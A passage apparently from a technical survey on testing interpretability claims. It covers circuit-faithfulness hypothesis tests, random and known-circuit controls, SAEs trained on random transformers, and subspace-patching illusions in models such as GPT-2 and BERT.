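The test removes edges one at a time, so two edges that back each other up can both appear unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion accounted for this by removing other heads first, which is how the backup name movers passed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines several kinds of minimality. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks its faithfulness. A stronger one requires this of every component, and the strongest, cardinal-minimality, requires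 that no smaller circuit be faithful.

### How six circuits did

Two of the six circuits are synthetic, built into their models by the Tracr compiler. One reverses a short sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a string. The other four come from trained models. The induction circuit is in a two-layer transformer, and the docstring circuit is in a four-layer one. The docstring circuit fills in argument names in the documentation of a Python function. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

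| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which it beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but see below |
| IOI | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
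| Greater-than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (under 0.001) | Fail |

The original table uses ticks and crosses, and a tick means that the circuit passed the test. The caption says a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis, but this must be a mistake, because a rejection counts against the circuit in these three tests. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high to reject the null hypothesis. The appendix also counts retaining the null hypothesis of independence as a pass.

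The paper reports conflicting results for the docstring circuit. The main text counts it as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's 24 edges stood out from the random ones. If the appendix is right, the docstring circuit fails all three tests.

The minimality failures were useful because they pointed to smaller circuits. In the introduction, Shi and colleagues report that they could remove 20 percent of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model. In the detailed results, the figure is about 20 percent for IOI and about 50 percent for greater-than. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, probably because of the negative name mover heads.

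### Passing for lack of data

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property. A circuit passes unless there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so a small dataset makes passing easier.

With 40 prompts, the equivalence test rejects the null hypothesis only if the circuit wins on 10 or fewer, or on 30 or more. If a circuit's true win rate is 30 percent, well outside the tolerated range, the test would reject the null hypothesis only about 31 percent of the time. With 400 prompts, it would do so more than 99 percent of the time. A researcher who collects less data is therefore more likely to report an ideal circuit.

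Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. This matters little for equivalence, which all four trained circuits failed badly, but more for the induction circuit's pass on independence, which rests on 40 sequences of text. The induction circuit's HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for IOI and docstring, which both failed. HSIC values from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but low power could easily explain why the induction circuit passed when the other two failed. The test set for the Tracr reversal circuit is even smaller, containing only the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3.

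One remedy is to swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis would then be that the circuit outperforms the full model on at most 40 percent or at least 60 percent of prompts, and rejecting it would be positive evidence of equivalence. No result from 40 prompts could reject this null hypothesis, but with 400 prompts the test would reject it about 98 percent of the time if the circuit matched the model perfectly. The hypotheses are harder to swap in the independence test, because someone would first have to decide how much dependence is negligible.

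Researchers can calculate the power of the test they use. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) does this for a test of whether ablation changes a target activation by more than a set margin. In one example, the test could reach its corrected significance threshold with as few as 13 inputs, but it needed about 70 to have a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size.

### Comparison with random circuits

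The sufficiency and partial-necessity tests reverse this arrangement, so a circuit passes only if there is evidence in its favor. They compare the circuit with random circuits from the same model.

For sufficiency, let F be the average distance between a circuit's score and the model's, so that a lower F means a more faithful circuit. The null hypothesis is

P(F(C) < F(random circuit)) ≤ 0.9

or, in words, that C is more faithful than at most 90 percent of random circuits. Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and count how many C beats. Suppose it beats 97. If its true rate were exactly 90 percent, the probability of three or fewer losses would be

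Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.008

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons are losses. That is below 0.05, so the circuit passes. With 96 wins the p-value is 0.024, but with 95 it is 0.058 and the circuit fails. A circuit that truly beats 95 percent of random circuits would pass only about 44 percent of the time. Drawing 1,000 random circuits instead would make a pass almost certain, and this is cheap, since the researchers' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes. Extra draws do nothing about the choice of prompts, however. The p-value covers only the luck involved in drawing random circuits.

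The meaning of a pass depends on the size of the random circuits. Shi and colleagues build each one by taking random walks from the input to the output and adding the paths until the circuit reaches a chosen number of edges. If the random circuits are the same size as C, a pass shows only that C is better than edges chosen at random. Larger random circuits contain more of the model and are usually harder to beat. The largest possible random circuit is the whole model, which is perfectly faithful to itself. Even below that size, some random circuits will contain all of C and should do about as well as C. If 30 percent of them contain C, requiring C to beat 90 percent is unreasonable, and they suggest a target of at most 70 percent.

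The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30 percent. The stronger result for the IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2, may mostly reflect their size. A random circuit that kept each edge independently with probability 0.9 would contain all six edges of the induction circuit 53 percent of the time, but would almost never contain all 963 edges of the IOI circuit. Many of the random circuits compared with a small, accurate circuit will therefore include it. If the circuit is the whole mechanism, the share of random circuits that match it should be close to the share that contain it. Shi and colleagues checked this, and the induction circuit did better than the docstring one.

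The null hypothesis for partial necessity is that knocking out C does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90 percent of the time. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits were the same size as C and came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include C's own edges.

Surprisingly, for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing everything amounts to running the model on the corrupted prompt. In IOI that prompt mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference should be near zero. Replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of activations from two prompts, which could push the wrong name ahead. Shi and colleagues concluded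 that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Beating another task's circuit

Outperforming random circuits of the same size is a useful but weak test, because many poor explanations could pass it too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares random circuits with circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models. At the size where each discovered circuit first reached 85 percent faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than the random circuits, so the random circuits were recovering essentially nothing.

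*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared each task's circuit with circuits for other tasks, which is a harder test than comparing it with random components. The paper extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one automated circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another.

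The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than other tasks' circuits, but the circuits varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Only about 4 percent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits.

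The shared parts may well be real, general-purpose machinery, as Li and Subramani point out. An addition circuit that includes them isn't wrong, and the model may be unable to add without them. But the random comparison doesn't support the stronger claim that the circuit is specific to addition. Anyone making that claim should compare the circuit with circuits for other tasks.

### Models with known circuits

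Another way to assess a test is to try it on a model whose mechanism is already known. This positive control complements the negative control of analysing a randomised network, where there should be nothing to find.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. In the compiled model, an MLP writes 1 if the current token is x and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages those values over the positions so far. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so researchers know exactly where each one is represented.

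The Tracr circuits passed all of the idealized tests, but this is only limited evidence that the tests work. Shi and colleagues could not apply the equivalence test, because the circuit and the model give identical scores. The test would record zero wins and fail a perfect circuit, so they counted the circuits as equivalent by design. The other passes show that the tests can accept a correct circuit in an easy case. A fuller control would also check whether the tests reject deliberately wrong circuits, such as ones with an edge missing.

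Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and their features do not overlap. Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting model into a smaller residual stream to make it more realistic. It still sorted almost perfectly, but it now stored each token's target position as a single number instead of giving each possible position its own slot, so the original program no longer described the model exactly. They advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

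In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a more realistic set of 86 models to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They paired each node of the known circuit with part of a new transformer and ran interchange interventions during training, penalising the transformer whenever its output differed from the known circuit's. They also patched the unpaired parts and penalised any resulting change in the output, because an earlier form of this training had left those parts free to influence the answer. The weights of the finished models look much more like those of ordinary networks.

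On 16 of these models, ACDC, an automated method that intervenes on edges, was clearly better at finding the known circuit than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, partly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods.

The models show some signs of artificiality. Parts outside the known circuits affected the output under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though zero ablation is unreliable. The models also have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how long they trained, and this may make gradient-based methods less effective.

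Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that can't find the circuit in these small models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *MIB*. They ran the same methods on an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit and on ordinary models. For the known circuit, they measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. For ordinary models, they measured the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

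| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaged between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

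Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but did best on GPT-2 small. Information flow routes tied with one of the gradient methods on the known circuit but did much worse than that method on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its uneven results.

These results suggest that neither success nor failure carries over reliably, but they do not prove it, because the two columns measure different things. A method can find edges that reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour without finding the edges the model uses. To check whether a method finds the edges a model uses, researchers would need a normally trained language model whose full circuit they already knew, and they do not have one.

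## Running the same analysis where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Methods standard at the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan measures thousands of small volumes of brain separately, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. If researchers test 50,000 volumes of pure noise at a threshold of 0.001, they should expect about 50 to pass.

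The salmon was a negative control. Interpretability researchers can create a similar control by running the same analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the claimed mechanism. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, and looked for signs that it could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran it on 300 IMDb reviews, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens, and analysed the averages in two ways.

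One analysis split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and correlated each component with the reviews' labels. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. With 300 reviews, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for that, though it explains only 1.3 percent of the variance. If there were 600 combinations of layer and component, about 30 would fall below 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction would raise the required correlation to about 0.23. Méloux and colleagues deliberately omitted the correction to imitate the salmon study, and do not expect these correlations to survive it.

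The other analysis trained a probe on each layer, and the probes predicted the labels of held-out reviews better than chance. Méloux and colleagues call the whole demonstration the easy case because a correction removes it, but the correction seems to remove only the correlations. The probes' accuracy is probably not luck, because even a random BERT gives each word its own vector. A review full of "terrible" therefore has a different average vector from one full of "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. It would be a mistake to attribute the accuracy to something BERT had learned.

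Researchers had used such controls before. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, still looked plausible. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label and checked whether a probe could learn these labels as easily as real grammatical ones. A probe that does well on both may be memorising words.

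### A test against random networks

To turn this idea into a statistical test, researchers choose a score, such as probe accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then build B null models, repeat the whole analysis on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) ÷ (B + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the null models' scores. If that is true and B is 20, all 21 scores are interchangeable, and the trained network has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. A trained network that outscores all 20 null models therefore gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below 0.05. The 1 in the numerator counts the observed score itself. Without it, the p-value would be zero, but 20 draws can't show that a null model would never score as high.

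With 20 draws, a single null model that does as well as the trained network raises p to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the 0.05 threshold. A trained network that would beat 97 percent of all possible null models would therefore pass only 54 percent of the time. With 100 draws, it would pass 82 percent of the time, because up to four null scores could be as high as its own. A researcher who tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 draws, since with fewer no layer could reach the corrected threshold of 0.05 ÷ 12.

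Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing experiments, with 100 null models in each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is detectably better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
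| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings do much better | The final layers are clearly better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger experiment might detect it.

The geography experiment is more informative. Its null models kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe explained about 45 percent of the variance in location from the embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that baseline, so the trained layers add something. But someone who compared the final layers only with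 guessing would credit them with a lot of geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

### Choosing what to randomise

Null models differ in which structure they destroy and which they keep, so each one tests a different hypothesis. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which one they used. The table compares the main options.

| Null | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
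| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | Was the information there from the start? |
| One re-initialised block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Is there anything special about these neurons or directions? |
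| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the method fit arbitrary labels this well? |
| An early checkpoint | The same network with less training | Did later training produce the result? |

A badly chosen null can make a test useless. An ordinary linear probe does equally well on rotated activations because retraining it undoes the rotation, so every null score equals the observed one and p is 1, however much the network has learned. In the sentiment experiment, beating the shuffled-label scores shows that the probe has found a real pattern, but not that BERT learned it in training, since a probe on a BERT with random weights would probably pass the same test by using the words in the reviews.

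Many of these nulls take little compute. Researchers can rotate activations or shuffle labels without running the network again, and random weights require no training if the method only reads activations. SAEs are an exception because researchers must train a new one for each null model.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As another control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of token embeddings, drawing new noise each time a token appeared.

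They then scored how easily a language model could explain the SAE's latents, which are the coefficients on its dictionary entries. For each of 100 latents per SAE, the language model received text that activated the latent and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the latent. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

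Across model sizes and layers, the trained and random networks scored much closer to each other than to the noise control. The paper plots most of these results without numbers, but its appendix lists the scores and entropy of two randomly chosen latents in every fourth layer of the largest model. Entropy measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens, and is zero for a latent that responds to only one. Each average below covers only eight latents.

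| Network | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Untrained | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The entropies may explain why the scores are so similar. At every depth, latents from the untrained network mostly respond to a single token, such as a dollar sign or the word "rules", which a language model can easily describe and then recognise. In the trained network, later latents respond to a wider range of tokens and are harder to describe. In this small sample, the untrained network scores higher in the later layers. Researchers who trained dictionaries on a random one-layer model in 2023 also found many single-token features, along with others they could not make sense of.

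Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found anything the model learned to compute. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In the trained network, they found some latents with high entropy and high scores, which suggests that these respond to something more abstract than a particular word. Averaging over all latents hides this difference.

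Their evidence is a comparison of curves, not a Monte Carlo test. The SAEs for each version of the largest model took about 70 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so 20 null draws would have taken 1,400 hours. They did repeat the experiment with five random seeds on the smallest model.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomises the SAE instead of the network. It also tests SAEs on synthetic data with a known right answer.

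The synthetic data used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The SAEs were given the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

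TopK's success shows that the task was possible. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. All four designs still explained about 71 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least on data like this. Korznikov and colleagues drew their features independently, whereas real features are correlated, but a separate benchmark with correlated features gave a similar ranking.

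Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the experiment compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. A frozen decoder keeps the dictionary directions at their random starting values. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and learns only the thresholds and the dictionary. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value is at least 0.8. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

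| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other examples. It then measures how well that latent alone classifies them. Chance is 0.5, so the frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by accident, just as some voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan appeared active by accident.

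In the editing test, researchers swap selected latents between two subjects to change one fact without changing others. For example, the edited model should output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches the trained SAE on every measure, so their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The comparison in their abstract uses the best baseline for each measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three random seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed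 real differences in the other 19.

The soft-frozen decoder, which does best on editing, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a random starting direction has essentially no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature. That rules out a close match, but a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance and may be enough to represent something useful.

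Some of the ties in editing also mean little. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the target fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance in probing still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on Llama and about 0.51 on the later Gemma layer, so the near-ties there probably mean that neither kind of SAE could edit facts well.

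The interpretability scores are harder to dismiss. SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90, on a scale where chance is 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, so the measure can detect some kinds of randomness. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and the results support that narrower claim.

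### A random network is not an empty one

A common objection to these studies is that a random transformer is a worse control than the dead salmon. The salmon could not respond to the photographs at all, but a random transformer's architecture preserves much of the information in its input text. The residual stream carries each token's starting vector through every layer.

Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why an SAE can find structure there. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zero coefficients and D holds the directions that they multiply. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

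Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The coefficients are the same and only the directions have changed, so the output is still a sparse combination that an SAE could recover. Random layers may even add to this structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser coefficients. The researchers could not tell whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

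The noise control is closer to the dead salmon scan, because it removes any consistent relation between words and vectors. Explanation scores fell to chance in this control, as they should, so the scoring method does not give above-chance scores to every input. It probably detects real regularities in the text, which both trained and random networks preserve.

A failed control therefore shows that a score cannot separate the claimed mechanism from whatever the null model kept, but the mechanism may still be present. Suppose a researcher can decode location from a layer of a trained model and also from a random network. Her claim that location is decodable still stands, but only the improvement over the random network is evidence that the model learned to compute location in that layer. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, since the layers that failed to beat the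 random networks still contained plenty of grammatical information.

Passing this test rules out only the null hypothesis that the researcher tried. Even that has been called "a low bar", partly because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. A trained network may also beat a random one for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism.

### Unit tests for circuits

Random weights are an especially weak control for circuits, because a GPT-2 small with random weights cannot identify indirect objects and so has little behaviour for a circuit to explain. Controls within the trained model are usually more useful.

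One option is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the target word at 99.8 percent of its original value. Ablating circuits of 20 neurons, chosen separately for each of 16 prompts, left a median of 12 percent. The neurons in these circuits clearly matter, but the search selected them for their effect, which gave them an advantage over the random neurons.

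Researchers must also specify in advance which direction the difference should go. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tested whether heads that tend to be active together form circuits by comparing the effects of ablating them with those of random ablations. In the language model OLMoE, one group's effect was 5.64 standard deviations from the random average, but in the wrong direction. That result would be highly significant in a two-sided test, but the Monte Carlo formula above would give a p-value near 1 because it counts only null scores at least as large as the observed one.

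*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) combines such controls into a set of "mechanistic unit tests", named after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Suppose a researcher claims that a group of heads detects praise in film reviews, because ablating them makes a model less likely to call "The film was good" positive. The protocol asks four further questions:

1. Does the effect survive nuisance rewrites, which change the wording but not the meaning? It should also appear for "I enjoyed the film".
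2. Does the effect disappear on matched negatives, which look similar but lack the property? "The film was not good" contains the same word of praise but does not praise the film. If ablation has the same effect there, the heads may just detect the word "good".
3. Does the intervention avoid off-target damage? If the model also gets worse at grammar or arithmetic, the heads may do something much more general.
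4. Does the proposed mechanism beat cheap baselines with the same budget, such as an equal number of randomly chosen heads?

The answers to the last two questions depend on how strong the intervention is. A stronger one usually has a larger effect on the target, but it also does more damage elsewhere. The paper therefore plots the target effect against the off-target damage over a range of strengths and calls the curve a specificity frontier. A circuit looks specific if intervening on it affects the target more than intervening on the baselines does, for the same off-target damage. If the circuit's curve coincides with the baselines' curves, its larger effect at full strength may only mean that the intervention was stronger.

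The researcher chooses the rewrites, the negatives and the off-target tasks, so she could pass by choosing easy ones. The evidence for the protocol is still limited to one controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In the pilot, looking only at the target effect hid failures involving particular words and negation.

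## Explanations that pass a test and are still wrong

An explanation can beat every random baseline and still misdescribe what a network computes. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. The known illusions have different causes, so a check that detects one usually misses the others.

### A neuron that changes meaning with the dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described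 people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was random or had strongly activated something. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
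| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns are mostly real, but they aren't evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent them, because an arbitrary direction produces them just as often. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ from one dataset to another. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

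Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9 percent in all four, which is far more than chance would produce. But most of the trends in any one dataset did not hold in all of the other three. The remedy is to repeat the analysis on several datasets and to look at the whole range of activations as well as the top ten.

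### Patching a single direction

Patching looks safer than reading top examples because it changes the network and measures the result. But researchers who think a feature is a direction often patch only that direction, and this can create a route to the output that the network does not normally use. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

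Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network reads it. The number b controls the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). Patching a alone leaves the output the same because nothing reads a. Patching b alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching both gives (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged.

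Now she patches along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source has a projection of 1/√2 on v and the base has −1/√2, so the difference is √2. The patch therefore adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the base, which gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), an activation the network never produces by itself. The output changes as if the feature had appeared, because the patch has turned a difference in a into a change in b.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that MLPs commonly contain pairs of causally disconnected and dormant directions. A causally disconnected direction varies with a feature but doesn't affect the model's output, while a dormant direction can affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the feature. An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix that produces only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values,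 the matrix's null space, therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, but activations can still vary with a feature there.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, looking for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the intended effect, in this case making GPT-2 small prefer the repeated name. They trained one direction in the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

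| Location | What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | All hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

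When the score is above 100 percent, the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, patching one direction had a far larger effect than patching all the hidden values, as in the example with a and b. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect cannot depend on anything the MLP learned.

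The same pattern appeared for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one MLP direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the direction's null-space component was removed. ROME, a method for editing facts by changing one MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to a patch of this kind in layers 20 to 35. This probably explains why other researchers found that ROME could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

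### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reran the IOI experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They got similar results, with 70 percent of predictions matching in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, but they object to Makelov et al.'s interpretation.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that activations naturally vary in the null space, so a genuine representation can lie partly inside it. Losing the effect after removing that part would then not prove that the representation is spurious. They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as the true carrier of the signal. Wu and colleagues split its direction,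 (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full effect. The test therefore seems to reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

But this result depends on a remainder of length 0.45, while the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling the remainder makes the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so the full effect survives. (A footnote in the reply incorrectly predicts that rescaling would make the loss larger.) The supposedly illusory direction in the toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its full effect under the same procedure, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart. The network has a single output, so removing the null space leaves both pointing along (0, 2, 1).

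Wu and colleagues also argue that a patch which changes 4.2 percent of predictions has failed to find anything, compared with the roughly 85 percent they saw in their own work on the language model Alpaca. They correctly point out that the logit measure can fall by 50 percent when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the IOI effect is larger than that. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7 percent reduces the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Even so, a researcher who insisted on high accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction without having to think about null spaces.

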